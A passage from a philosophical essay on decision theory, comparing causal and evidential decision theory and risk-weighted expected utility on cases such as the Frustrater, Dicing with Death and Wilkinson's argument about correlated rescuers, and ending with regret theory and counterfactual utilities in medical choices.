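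Ahmed argues that causalists can't avoid the problem this easily. He adds a second button that also kills all psychopaths. It costs a small fee to press, and pressing it isn't evidence of anything about the person who does. Pressing this button is better than doing nothing, and pressing the original is better still, because it has the same effect without the fee. It seems to follow that pressing the original is better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing depends on what else the agent can do. If she must choose between the two buttons, a causalist knows that she will press the original, and so becomes confident that she is a psychopath. If she can do nothing instead, she remains fairly confident that she isn't. The two comparisons rely on different beliefs, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

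### Dicing with Death

In Ahmed's own unstable case, the man in Damascus has a coin. If he tosses it, he goes to Damascus on heads and Aleppo on tails. Death can't predict that he will toss it or how it will land. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously toss the coin, and should even pay to do so. An evidentialist agrees, because the man will almost certainly die if he chooses a city himself, but has an even chance of living if he tosses the coin.

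Risk aversion doesn't help a causalist reach this answer. At equilibrium, the man thinks he has a 50% chance of surviving whether he stays, flees or tosses the coin. If dying is worth −1,000 and living 0, REU with $r(p) = p^2$ scores all three options at −750. A different risk function would change the score, but the options would still tie, because they are the same gamble and any rule that scores only gambles must score them equally.

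The coin does replace one kind of uncertainty with another. If the man flees, he is either certain to die or certain to live, depending on what is in the book, and he doesn't know which. If he tosses the coin, he has an objective half chance of living. Solomon thinks he should be indifferent, since the coin is as likely to raise his chance of dying from zero to a half as to lower it from certainty to a half. His conclusion depends on using REU. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, a person can value a half chance of living at more than half the value of living. A causalist who does so would toss the coin, and would pay to toss it.

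Joyce has claimed that the Frustrater and Ahmed's case are equivalent. Solomon denies this, because the envelope carries no risk and the coin does. He finds it reassuring that risk aversion makes no difference in Dicing with Death, since an explanation that covered every awkward case would be suspicious. But that could also be a reason to doubt his explanation, because the coin and the envelope are both ways to avoid being at the mercy of a good predictor. If that is why people want them, a single explanation covers both cases without appealing to risk.

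### Caution or the predictor's accuracy

If the agent is certain that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, she is certain that each box contains 50 dollars. REU then scores each box at 50 whatever her risk function, so she takes a box. She also takes a box if she is merely confident enough of this, unless she considers only the worst case.

This makes it hard for a cautious causalist to settle on the envelope. If the predictor is 90% accurate and she decides to take the envelope, she should be 90% confident that the predictor expected this. With $r(p) = p^2$, each box then scores about 45, so she changes her mind. To keep to her decision, she would need to be far more cautious, with a risk function of about $p^{4.4}$. If the predictor were 99% accurate, she would need about $p^{45}$.

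The table shows how the case for the envelope changes with the predictor's accuracy, assuming that the two mistakes are equally likely. The middle column gives the average winnings of people who take a box. In the last column, we extend Solomon's equilibrium for $r(p) = p^2$ to other accuracies.

| Predictor's accuracy | Average winnings from a box | Causalist's confidence that she takes the envelope |
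|---|---|---|
| One third (no better than chance) | 50 | 100% |
| 80% | 15 | 96% |
| 90% | 7.50 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.75 | 78% |

As the predictor improves, people who take a box do worse, but the cautious causalist becomes less likely to take the envelope. When the predictor is no better than chance, a box is an ordinary gamble with an average payoff of 50 dollars, and she avoids it because it is risky. When the predictor is very accurate, leaning towards the envelope convinces her that each box contains 50 dollars. Her reason for taking the envelope is therefore different from that of someone who wants it because the predictor is accurate.

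Solomon answers that causalists can't accept that other reason. He says the only way to defend taking the envelope, whatever one's attitude to risk, is to point out that people who take a box leave with less than 40 dollars on average. That argument uses the probability of each prediction given the agent's choice, which causalists refuse to use in Newcomb's problem.

This position is consistent, but it overlooks the argument from guidance, which doesn't rely on the average winnings of people who take boxes or on an attitude to risk. Solomon's judgement is also weaker than the one Spencer and Wells started from. They think the agent is required to take the envelope, while he thinks she is permitted to take it if she is cautious and has suitable beliefs about the prediction.

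A version with more money in the boxes is harder for his explanation to handle. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), double the money in the boxes to 200 dollars and leave 40 in the envelope. They think the envelope is just as attractive as before, because the predictor is still as good at frustrating people. But for a causalist with $r(p) = p^2$, at least one box now scores 50 or more, whatever she believes about the prediction. With $r(p) = p^3$ she can still take the envelope, but at equilibrium she is only about 47% confident that she will. Someone who shares Borchert and Spencer's judgement would have to be more cautious than someone who wants the envelope only in the original case.

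Spencer and Wells also describe a case in which caution cannot explain the choice they recommend. An agent presses a white or a black button and receives what is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put 100 dollars in the box it expected her not to choose. She gets an extra 5 dollars for pressing with her right hand, but the predictor is 90% accurate about people who use their right hand and only 50% accurate about people who use their left. On average, she gets 15 dollars if she uses her right hand and 50 if she uses her left, and Spencer and Wells think she should use her left. Yet whichever button she presses, and whatever is in the boxes, she would get 5 dollars more by using her right hand, so under CDT every scoring rule that respects dominance favours the right hand.

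Spencer and Wells deny that this is just Newcomb's problem again, because every room contains 105 dollars and so nobody chooses in a richer room than anyone else. Causalists can probably resist this case more easily than the original, though. A friend who could see inside the boxes would always tell the agent to use her right hand, but would never tell the agent to take or leave the envelope before looking inside. After looking, the friend would always recommend a box, but which one would depend on what she saw.

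### Two rooms

*An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) adds an earlier choice between two rooms. In Room 1 the agent gets 35 dollars, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. A risk-neutral causalist knows that in Room 2 she would take a box. When choosing a room, she can only predict that later choice, so she estimates its results using the probability of each prediction given what she does in Room 2. With a 90% accurate predictor she expects 7.50 dollars from Room 2, so she chooses Room 1. Spencer thinks this is irrational, because in Room 2 she could have taken 40 dollars. His *Guaranteed Principle* says that she should turn down a guaranteed sum in favor of a choice in which some option guarantees her more.

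Spencer and Wells had noticed a related effect. A risk-neutral causalist takes the envelope if she must decide whether to take it or give it up before choosing between the boxes. She rejects it only when she chooses among all three options at once.

According to Solomon, risk aversion solves this problem too, because a cautious causalist expects to take the envelope in Room 2 and so enters for the 40 dollars. But this works only if she is sure enough that she will take it. At Solomon's equilibrium she is 85% confident, and she has about an 87% chance of leaving Room 2 with at least 40 dollars. With $r(p) = p^2$, the REU of entering is therefore about 40 × 0.87², or 30, which is less than the 35 for Room 1. So she chooses Room 1, and her caution is part of the reason, since Room 2 pays slightly more than 35 dollars on average.

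Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational have another difficulty. They can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as misplaced caution, but they can't dismiss the appeal of Room 2 that way, because preferring a sure 40 dollars to a sure 35 has nothing to do with risk. Solomon mentions that Gerard Rothfus's version of CDT, in which agents evaluate whole plans, may avoid choosing Room 1.

### Other ways to reach the envelope

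Some philosophers have changed CDT's treatment of unstable decisions without making the agent risk-averse. An option is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent supposes that she will take it. On one view, she should choose among the ratifiable options if there are any, and otherwise choose the option with the highest evidential average. An agent who follows this rule takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No option in the Frustrater is ratifiable, so there she uses the evidential average and takes the envelope.

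Skyrms gives a counterexample with three shells, J, K and L. If a predictor expected the agent to choose J, it put $1 there and nothing in the others. If it expected K, it put $9 in K, $10 in L and nothing in J. If it expected L, it put $9 in L, $10 in K and nothing in J. Only J is ratifiable, so on this view she should choose J even when she is nearly certain that she won't and that J is therefore empty. Spencer and Wells think this case refutes the view.

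Gallow instead compares options in pairs, asking how much better the other option would look if the agent planned to take each one. With a perfect predictor, planning to take a box makes the envelope look 40 dollars better, while planning to take the envelope makes a box look only 10 dollars better, so Gallow's theory favours the envelope. When the boxes contain 200 dollars, the second figure rises to 60, and the theory favours a box. In Spencer's later theory, the agent uses the most detailed causal information that still leaves her with a stable best choice. This theory favours the envelope in both versions.

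Borchert and Spencer devised a harder test by combining the version with 200 dollars and a problem like Newcomb's. The agent can take the envelope for free, as before, or pay 20 dollars for it. A second predictor has added 40 dollars to the envelope and to each box if it expected her to pay. Taking the envelope for free is always 20 dollars better than paying for it, just as taking both boxes is always better in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater would presumably take the free envelope in this one. But she takes a box on Gallow's theory and pays for the envelope on Spencer's. No weighted average of causal and evidential expected utility favours the free envelope either.

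A sufficiently cautious causalist can take the safe envelope. She never pays, because REU respects dominance. If her risk function is $r(p) = p^3$ and she is sure that the first predictor expected her to take a box, but thinks A and B equally likely, each box scores 25 and the free envelope scores 40. She prefers the envelope only while she doubts that the predictor expected her to take it.

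## Saving lives when many others choose as you do

In the Frustrater, being cautious gave a causalist a way to take the safe option. Wilkinson argues that an evidentialist can't be cautious in moral choices, or at least that her caution will make no practical difference. If he is right, accepting EDT settles how to score moral gambles, given a few claims about morality and the universe.

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a gamble that saves three people with probability one half and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average. But if utility equals the number of lives saved and $r(p) = p^2$, the gamble's REU is 3 × ¼ = 0.75, which is less than the sure option's 1, so she saves the one.

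Now suppose she has a twin on a distant planet who faces the same choice with a separate coin and always chooses as she does. Neither can affect the other, but under EDT she supposes that her twin takes whichever option she takes. Playing safe therefore saves two people for certain. Gambling saves at least three with probability ¾ and six with probability ¼, so it scores 3 × (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 1.875, still less than 2. With a second twin, gambling scores

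$$3\left[\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2\right] \approx 3.094$$

and playing safe scores 3. She now gambles, although her risk function is the same as before. With 100 rescuers, gambling scores about 141.5 and playing safe 100.

Wilkinson thinks all of us are in this position. The universe probably contains a vast number of agents who resemble us and face choices with similar stakes and odds. Under EDT, each person's choice is evidence about what those agents choose. The evidence may be weak, but with so many agents, a small change in the proportion who gamble is a large change in the number who do.

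Morality then requires the rescuer to care what those agents achieve. On the moral theories Wilkinson considers, a life saved in another galaxy counts as much as one saved here, and the value of a world is the sum of the values of everything in it. But someone choosing only for herself can ignore what strangers win, so an evidentialist can still be cautious about her own money in Newcomb's problem.

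If both premises hold, the rescuer is in effect choosing between $n$ copies of the safe option and $n$ copies of the gamble, for some enormous $n$. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent copies of a gamble is very likely to be close to its expected value. So the option with the higher expected value is almost certain to save more people in total, and both cautious and risk-neutral agents will agree that it is better.

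### How many copies are enough

In Wilkinson's own example, the two options are much closer in expected value. The rescuer can save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, saving 38 people if it lands on 0. The wheel saves 38/37 people on average (about 1.027). For a single choice, it scores far below the safe option under both square-root utility and REU with $r(p) = p^2$. Wilkinson claims in his draft that 1,000 repetitions make the wheel slightly better under both rules. The claim is right for square-root utility but wrong for REU.

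The total from many copies roughly follows a normal distribution. On average, the worse of two draws from a normal distribution falls about 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and with $r(p) = p^2$ that average is the REU. So for large $n$,

$$REU \approx n\mu - 0.56\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of one copy and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, which is about 6.16 for the wheel. A thousand spins save 1,027 people on average, but caution takes off about 110, which leaves a score of 917 against 1,000 for playing safe. The wheel becomes better only after about 16,500 spins.

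Even with a thousand spins, the wheel has only about a 53% chance of landing on 0 at least 27 times, the number needed to save more than 1,000 people.

Wilkinson makes a similar mistake in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, a companion paper about repeated choices within one person's life. In his example, one charity cures one person of blindness for certain, and another has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. He says that someone with $r(p) = p^2$ will prefer the second charity if she faces the choice at least 11 times. But 11 donations to the second charity still have a 90% chance of curing nobody. He also gives 10,000 donations to it a score of about 10,100, but that is the average number of people cured, and the REU is about 9,530.

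The table shows how many copies each gamble needs before it is better than helping one person for certain. The large figures for REU come from the approximation above.

| Gamble | Square-root utility | REU, $r(p) = p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, chance 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 38 people, chance 1/37 | about 360 | about 16,500 |
| 101 people, chance 1/100 | about 2,540 | about 321,000 |

These corrections don't refute the argument, because the better gamble's advantage grows in proportion to $n$, while the deduction for risk grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. But they show that $n$ may need to be very large when the averages are close.

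### Rescuers who stay cautious

For any finite number of copies, some risk functions are steep enough to keep a rescuer cautious, and with some attitudes to risk, a rescuer stays cautious however many copies there are.

If two options have the same average, the deduction for risk never disappears. Suppose the gamble saves two people with probability one half, so it saves one on average, the same as the safe option. With $r(p) = p^2$, a million copies of the gamble score about 999,440, less than the million she could save for certain.

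With some utility functions, the rescuer also stays cautious even when the gamble saves more people on average. For example, let the utility of saving $v$ people be $1 - 2^{-v}$. This function has *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that a person's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much she already has. If $n$ rescuers each play safe, the utility is $1 - 0.5^n$. If each takes a separate gamble on saving three people or nobody, the expected utility is $1 - 0.5625^n$, which is lower for every $n$.

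According to a theorem of Wilkinson's, functions of this kind, with constant absolute risk aversion, are the only exceptions when the averages differ. This seems too narrow to us. The average of two such functions, $1 - 2^{-v}$ and $1 - 4^{-v}$, has absolute risk aversion that falls steadily as $v$ increases, but it still favours playing safe for every $n$ because both functions do.

REU has a similar exception if the risk function jumps at certainty. Suppose $r(p) = 0.6p$ for every probability below 1, and $r(1) = 1$, so the rescuer attaches a special value to certainty. Any finite number $n$ of copies of the gamble leaves some chance of saving nobody, so the copies together score 0.6 × 1.5$n$ = 0.9$n$, while playing safe scores $n$.

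Wilkinson accepts that such exceptions prevent the argument from establishing risk neutrality in a finite universe, so he relies on the possibility that the universe is infinite.

### Infinitely many rescuers

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many near-duplicates of every person. If so, infinitely many people are saved whether the rescuers gamble or play safe, so we can't rank the two worlds by comparing totals.

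Wilkinson ranks two worlds with a principle he calls *Expansionism*. We choose any point in space and time, add up the differences in value between the worlds within some distance of it, and let the distance grow. If one world eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, whichever point we start from, that world is better.

Each rescuer who gambles saves either two more people than she would by playing safe, or one fewer. On average she saves half a person more. The strong law of large numbers implies that, with probability 1, the running total of these differences eventually becomes positive and stays positive as the region grows to include more rescuers. So the world in which the rescuers gamble is better with probability 1.

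At that point the scoring rule no longer matters. One option is certain to turn out better, so the rescuer doesn't have to weigh a good result against a bad one. Anyone who accepts even a weak form of dominance must prefer that option, whether her risk function is $p^2$ or $p^{1000}$. This use of dominance doesn't beg the question against EDT, since it compares the gambles that EDT already assigns to each option.

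The argument also removes the exceptions that held in the finite case. A rescuer with utility $1 - 2^{-v}$ plays safe if there are any finite number of copies of her, even a trillion, but must gamble if there are infinitely many. Wilkinson warns against assuming that what holds for every finite number also holds at infinity. For example, if we keep doubling a square's width and halving its height, its area never changes, but the line it approaches has no area. His argument avoids this mistake by comparing the infinite worlds directly. Still, it makes her choice depend on whether the universe is infinite or just enormous, which she couldn't determine from anything she could observe nearby.

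When the averages are equal, the running total keeps crossing zero, so neither world stays ahead. Expansionism then does not rank the options, whereas a risk-neutral person would call them equally good. Wilkinson describes his result in such cases as weaker than risk neutrality but consistent with it.

Under principles like Expansionism, the ranking of worlds can change if the same people, with the same levels of welfare, merely live in different places. This is hard to accept as a moral view. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) admit that it holds for the close relative of Expansionism they use in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. But they also cite Amanda Askell's result that anyone who insists that location doesn't matter, and accepts some other plausible assumptions, must treat many infinite worlds as incomparable. A rescuer could avoid Wilkinson's conclusion by accepting this incomparability,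 but she would also lose many ordinary moral comparisons.

### Doubts about the other agents

Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, but Wilkinson replies that a moderate probability that it is would be enough for his argument. Gambling is infinitely better if there are infinitely many rescuers, while playing safe might be better by only a finite amount if there are finitely many. A rescuer can resist this argument if her utility has an upper limit, as Arrow proposed for the St Petersburg game, or if her risk function gives small probabilities no weight. Wilkinson thinks it would be bizarre to let a finite gain outweigh a 10% or 50% chance of an infinite one.

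He also says that a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 would be enough, but this reply is weaker. To play safe, the rescuer only has to refuse to let a one-in-a-thousand chance of infinite value decide every moral question she faces. People who put a limit on utility so that they don't have to pay any price, however high, for the St Petersburg game already have a reason to refuse.

Another worry concerns agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does. Suppose that, of five rescuers including her, three always choose alike and the other two choose the opposite. If she belongs to the three and gambles, there are three gambles and two safe rescues, with an REU of 3.094 + 2 = 5.094. If she plays safe, there are two gambles and three safe rescues, with an REU of 1.875 + 3 = 4.875. She therefore gambles, as a risk-neutral person would. If she belongs to the two, the figures are reversed and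 she plays safe. A risk-neutral person would do the same, because playing safe is then evidence of more gambles elsewhere. Contrary agents can therefore change which option is better without making her more cautious than a risk-neutral person.

Wilkinson expects contrary agents to be in the minority. The rescuer knows of at least one agent who chooses as she does, herself, and probably of many others who are similar, so she would have to be in a surprisingly special position for most of the distant agents to be her opposites. This inference is reasonable, but it gives her more reason to expect that others reason as she does than that they share her values, since an agent might think exactly as she does and want people to die.

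MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance between helpful and harmful agents would be a remarkable coincidence. But even if the rescuer knows there is an imbalance, her choice gives her no evidence that the world as a whole is better unless she has some idea which kind is more common.

One could also extend the tickle defence to distant agents by arguing that a rescuer learns everything relevant about them from her inclination to gamble, so her choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson replies that distant agents resemble her both in their inclinations and in how they respond to them, and that she discovers how she responds only by choosing. This seems right if she is still undecided, but her choice would provide less evidence if she could predict it from her reasoning beforehand.

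### Treatments that work everywhere or nowhere

So far each rescuer has had a separate coin. Suppose instead that the gamble is an untried treatment that works either for everyone or for no one, with equal probability. If $n$ rescuers use it, they save $3n$ people or nobody. With $r(p) = p^2$, using the treatment scores $0.75n$ and playing safe scores $n$. With square-root utility, the scores are about $0.87\sqrt{n}$ and $\sqrt{n}$. In both cases the ratio between the two scores is the same for every $n$, so a rescuer with a billion copies should be exactly as cautious as one with none.

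Even in an infinite universe, neither option dominates, because the world where everyone uses the treatment has a 50% chance of being infinitely better and a 50% chance of being infinitely worse.

Wilkinson recognises that results can be correlated, and cites a theorem of Sergei Bernstein that extends the law of large numbers to such cases under two conditions. The variance of each result must be bounded, and the correlation between agents' results must approach zero as the distance between the agents grows. He finds the second condition highly plausible, because the outcome of our own choice should give us less and less evidence about outcomes further away.

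That is true of local luck. A lifeboat capsizing here is almost no evidence about whether one capsizes in another galaxy. But whether a drug cures a disease depends on chemistry and biology, and the agents most like the rescuer are treating patients most like hers. If the drug cures her patient, it will presumably cure an exact duplicate of that patient at any distance. The correlation doesn't weaken with distance, so Bernstein's condition fails. The same problem arises whenever the rescuer is unsure of a general fact, such as a law of nature or whether a teaching method suits human children.

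Many real gambles combine local luck with uncertainty about a general fact. Suppose the treatment works in either 90% or 10% of places, and the rescuer thinks these equally likely. Her own chance of success is still one half. If a very large number $n$ of rescuers use the treatment, they save about $2.7n$ people or about $0.3n$. With $r(p) = p^2$, the treatment's score is $0.3n + ¼ × 2.4n = 0.9n$, so she chooses the safe option however many rescuers there are. If the two possible rates are 80% and 20%, the score is $1.05n$ and she uses the treatment.

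Repetition therefore removes the risk from local luck but not the risk that every copy shares. This seems to us the most serious gap in Wilkinson's argument. In medicine and public policy, people often worry less about bad luck in one place than about whether the whole approach is mistaken, and an evidentialist can be as cautious about that as anyone else.

A smaller difficulty remains even where correlation fades. As far as we know, Bernstein's theorem is a *weak* law of large numbers, which shows that the average is probably close to the expected value for any given large $n$. Expansionism requires a strong law, because the better world has to stay ahead in all larger regions. A strong law might hold if the correlation faded quickly enough, but fading alone doesn't guarantee it.

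The condition on variance may also fail when a choice could affect the distant future. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution like that of the Pasadena game. In that game, a relative of the St Petersburg game, gains and losses alternate and the average depends on the order in which one adds them. He even uses this to argue for moral risk aversion. His argument about evidentialists is meant for decisions with limited stakes.

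### Repeated choices without EDT

The idea that repetition can make a risk worth taking doesn't depend on EDT. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson replied in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that a long series makes a loss unlikely but greatly increases the largest possible loss. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility must refuse the series if they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during it.

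REU allows the colleague's preferences. With utility equal to dollars and $r(p) = p^2$, one bet scores −25, two score −12.50, three score about 9.40 and a hundred score about 4,155. His bet is a version of the rescuer's choice, since her gamble saves either two more lives than the safe option or one fewer.

In real life, such bets come one at a time. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, gives the example of someone who must decide each day whether to cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or catch an unreliable train. Suppose she is *resolute*: she picks the best plan for her whole life and sticks to it. If she uses REU, her best plan will include nearly every small gamble with a favourable average, so she will act almost like an expected-utility maximiser. Thoma concludes that REU fails to justify the everyday caution that made it attractive. If she instead applies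 REU to each choice on its own, she will be cautious, but her decisions will depend on how she happens to frame them.

In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) argues that taking the long view won't change what a risk-averse person does. She can intend to accept tomorrow's bet, but she can't make tomorrow's choice today. If she has learned the results of all the earlier bets by the time she reaches the last one, she faces a single bet and refuses it. Knowing this, she also refuses the one before, and so on back to the first. At each point she hopes she will accept the later bets, but she refuses the current one. Stefánsson compares her to herders who ruin a shared pasture because none of them has a reason to hold back alone. Thoma points out that this reasoning can't start if the person never knows which bet is the last.

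It also matters whether the safe option is completely safe. Wilkinson considers someone whose cautious choice cures one person with probability 0.9. Even if she expects to choose cautiously for the rest of her life, her later choices add a lot of uncertainty to the total. If she has enough of them ahead, a continuous risk function will rank the gamble with the higher average above the cautious option. Near the end of her life, she becomes cautious again. She may also be cautious when the stakes are too high for any ordinary series of later choices to outweigh, as in Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion still matters over a single lifetime of choices.

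He can consistently think that it doesn't hold up under EDT. A person makes a limited number of choices and may face the most important ones only once. But in a large enough universe, many other agents face a decision like Truman's, and under EDT their choices provide the repetitions that are missing from a single life.

A causalist can't ignore those agents either if she scores the total number of lives saved. Suppose a stranger on a distant planet takes the gamble on three lives, whatever the causalist does. If she plays safe, the total will be one or four with equal probability, which scores 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75. If she gambles too, the total scores 1.875, so she gambles. She would have played safe if the stranger had. An evidentialist with one twin plays safe, because she compares 1.875 with the two lives saved for certain if both play safe.

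Independent risks elsewhere can therefore push a causalist towards risk neutrality even if her choice isn't correlated with other people's. Wilkinson mentions this background uncertainty as a further reason for risk neutrality, and it also makes his conclusion less specific to EDT than it first appears. The causalist could avoid the effect by scoring only the difference she makes, but she would then be valuing that difference rather than the total.

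### Correlated agents and uncertainty about EDT

Correlated agents may matter even to someone who thinks EDT is probably false. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box has one dose, and the opaque box has ten if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only the opaque box.

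Suppose she is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and weights the stakes under each theory by her confidence in it. Taking both boxes is then worth 0.99 of a life and taking one is worth 0.088, so she takes both. For her to take one, the stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high. Correlated agents can raise them that much without changing the stakes under CDT. If her taking one box makes each of 1,025 other agents one percentage point more likely to do the same, they count for as much as 10.25 perfect copies of her, which brings the total to 11.25 when her own choice is included.

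Whether she should hedge between decision theories in this way is controversial. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be reckless not to pay five dollars for a book that proved which theory was right, even though neither theory recommends buying it to someone who is certain of that theory. But a rule for hedging is itself a decision theory, and she might doubt it and need another rule to deal with that doubt. They call this a major challenge and do not resolve it.

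Their calculation also assumes that she should average across theories, which a cautious person might not do. If she instead applied $r(p) = p^2$ to her confidence in each theory, counting only what each option gains over the other, her 1% confidence in EDT would get a weight of 0.0001. By our arithmetic, she would then need about 111,000 weakly correlated agents instead of 1,025. That is still far fewer than the 10¹⁶ future lives that Nick Bostrom thinks the Earth alone could support.

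## Scoring an outcome against what another choice would have brought

All the scoring rules we have compared depend only on the gamble, so each gives equal scores to two acts that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Other rules also depend on what the agent would have got by choosing differently, and these can give different scores to acts that offer the same gamble.

Suppose someone can take one of two bets on a single throw of a fair die. Bet A pays the number thrown, in dollars. Bet B pays one dollar more than that number, except that a six pays one dollar.

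| Throw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Bet B pays | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Under EDT, CDT and FDT alike, each bet has a one-in-six chance of paying each sum from 1 to 6 dollars. But B pays one dollar more than A if the die lands on 1 through 5, and five dollars less if it lands on 6. Someone who takes B and sees a six knows that A would have paid her six dollars.

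### Regret theory

In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), Bell suggested that expected utility theory may appear to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. A person who learns that another option would have turned out better may feel regret, and she may give up some money to avoid that feeling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. On both theories, the value of taking A when the alternative is B has the form

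$$\sum_i p_i\,[a_i + R(a_i - b_i)]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of state $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the utilities of the two bets in that state. The function $R$ is negative when the chosen bet does worse than the other (regret), positive when it does better (rejoicing), and zero when they do equally well.

If $R$ is proportional to the difference, A and B tie, because B's five small advantages balance its one large disadvantage. If a five-dollar gap matters more than five times as much as a one-dollar gap, counting regret and rejoicing together, she prefers A. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses Bell's function $R(x) = 1 - e^{-\lambda x}$, which has this property for any positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and utility equal to dollars, A is worth about 3.11 and B about 1.96. Someone who cared only about how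 often she came out ahead would choose B.

This way of scoring can give a person circular preferences. Let bet C pay one dollar more than B on every throw, except that it pays one dollar where B pays six. Define D, E and F in the same way, each from the one before. B is better than C for the same reason that A is better than B, and so on down to E and F. But A is related to F as B is to A, so F is better than A. All six bets are the same gamble, yet a person who holds B will pay a cent to exchange it for A, another to exchange A for F, and so on through E, D and C until she holds B again and has lost six cents.

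She can avoid this by comparing all six bets at once, since each then has the same total regret and rejoicing and she has no reason to swap. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms like Savage's but without transitivity. When there are more than two acts, his axioms let the preference between any two depend on which others are available. That removes the cycle only if she knows from the start which bets she will be offered.

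Regret theory can explain some violations of expected utility, depending on how the lotteries are linked. Koch and colleagues show that Bell's function, with $\lambda$ at 0.003 or more, produces the common-ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000 but switch when both chances are divided by four. They assume that the two lotteries in each pair are independent. The effect disappears if a single draw from 100 tickets settles both lotteries in the second pair, with tickets 1–20 winning either prize and tickets 21–25 winning only the 3,000. Each gap between the two options is then the same size as in the first choice and a quarter as likely, so someone who chose the sure 3,000 should choose the 3,000 again. For a similar reason, the theory rules out choosing both A and D in Allais's problem when a single draw settles both lotteries in each pair. There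 is nothing to regret on tickets 1–89 in either pair, and the gaps on the other tickets are the same in both pairs.

### Patients who would have survived anyway

A doctor might care about what would have happened otherwise even if she never feels regret. Suppose that half of all patients with some disease survive if she treats them and half survive if she doesn't. There are many ways this could be true, and the two most extreme are these:

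| | Half the patients | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment never matters | survive either way | die either way |
| Treatment always matters | survive only if treated | survive only if untreated |

A doctor who can't tell the patients apart faces the same gamble in both cases, a one-half chance of survival whether or not she treats. But in the second case treatment kills half of her patients. If she thinks it is worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one, she may want to score the two cases differently. She could count 1 for each survivor and subtract 1 for each patient who dies because of the treatment. In the first case, where treatment never matters, treating and not treating both score ½ per patient. In the second, where it always matters, treating scores ½ − ½ = 0 and not treating still scores ½.

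The doctor can't learn from a clinical trial which case she is in. A trial gives the treatment to one group and withholds it from another, so it shows how many survive in each. Nobody is in both groups, so it never shows both results for the same patient. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) follows Pearl in describing three levels of causal question: what we can learn about one thing from seeing another, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently, given what in fact happened. We can answer a question at the second level with a trial, but the doctor needs an answer at the third to apply her scoring rule.

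Trials still put limits on the answer. Suppose that 90% of patients survive with treatment and 80% without. The share of patients who would survive without treatment but die with it could then be anywhere from 0 to 10%. With the scoring rule above, treating is at least as good as not treating throughout this range, so the doctor doesn't need to know more. If she subtracts 3 instead of 1 for each patient treatment kills, she should treat only if it kills fewer than one patient in thirty, and she can't learn from the trial whether it does.

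We described a supposition rule as matching each act with a gamble, but for these scoring rules it must give the probability of each combination of results, with one result for every act. Some versions of CDT can supply these probabilities. Lewis's hypotheses about how things depend on the agent's act can be detailed enough to include what each act would lead to. Setting one act at a time in a causal graph gives only a separate gamble for each act. These methods agreed in all the earlier cases because nothing in those cases depended on how the results of different acts were paired.

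### Axioms for counterfactual utility

Koch and colleagues call a utility function *counterfactual* if it depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen. When the two options are to treat or not to treat, such a function has the form $\tilde u(d; y_0, y_1)$, where $d$ is the decision, $y_0$ is the outcome without treatment and $y_1$ is the outcome with it. An ordinary utility function depends only on the decision and the outcome that occurs.

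Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities against critics who call them incoherent for violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They apply the axioms to enlarged outcomes, each of which combines the decision, all its possible results and the patient's known characteristics. "Died after treatment, but would have lived without it" is then a different outcome from "died after treatment, and would have died anyway". They assume that the doctor's ranking of probability distributions over these enlarged outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous, and obeys independence. It follows that she maximises the average of some counterfactual utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem directly, so the strength of the argument depends on whether the assumptions are reasonable.

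The assumptions about the doctor's preferences are strong. She has to compare treating patients in one population with not treating them in another, where the treatment might have different effects. She also has to rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as treating exactly those patients whom the treatment would save. Her choices within a single population would not determine her utilities, because adding to them any amount that depended only on what would happen to a patient with and without treatment would leave her choices the same.

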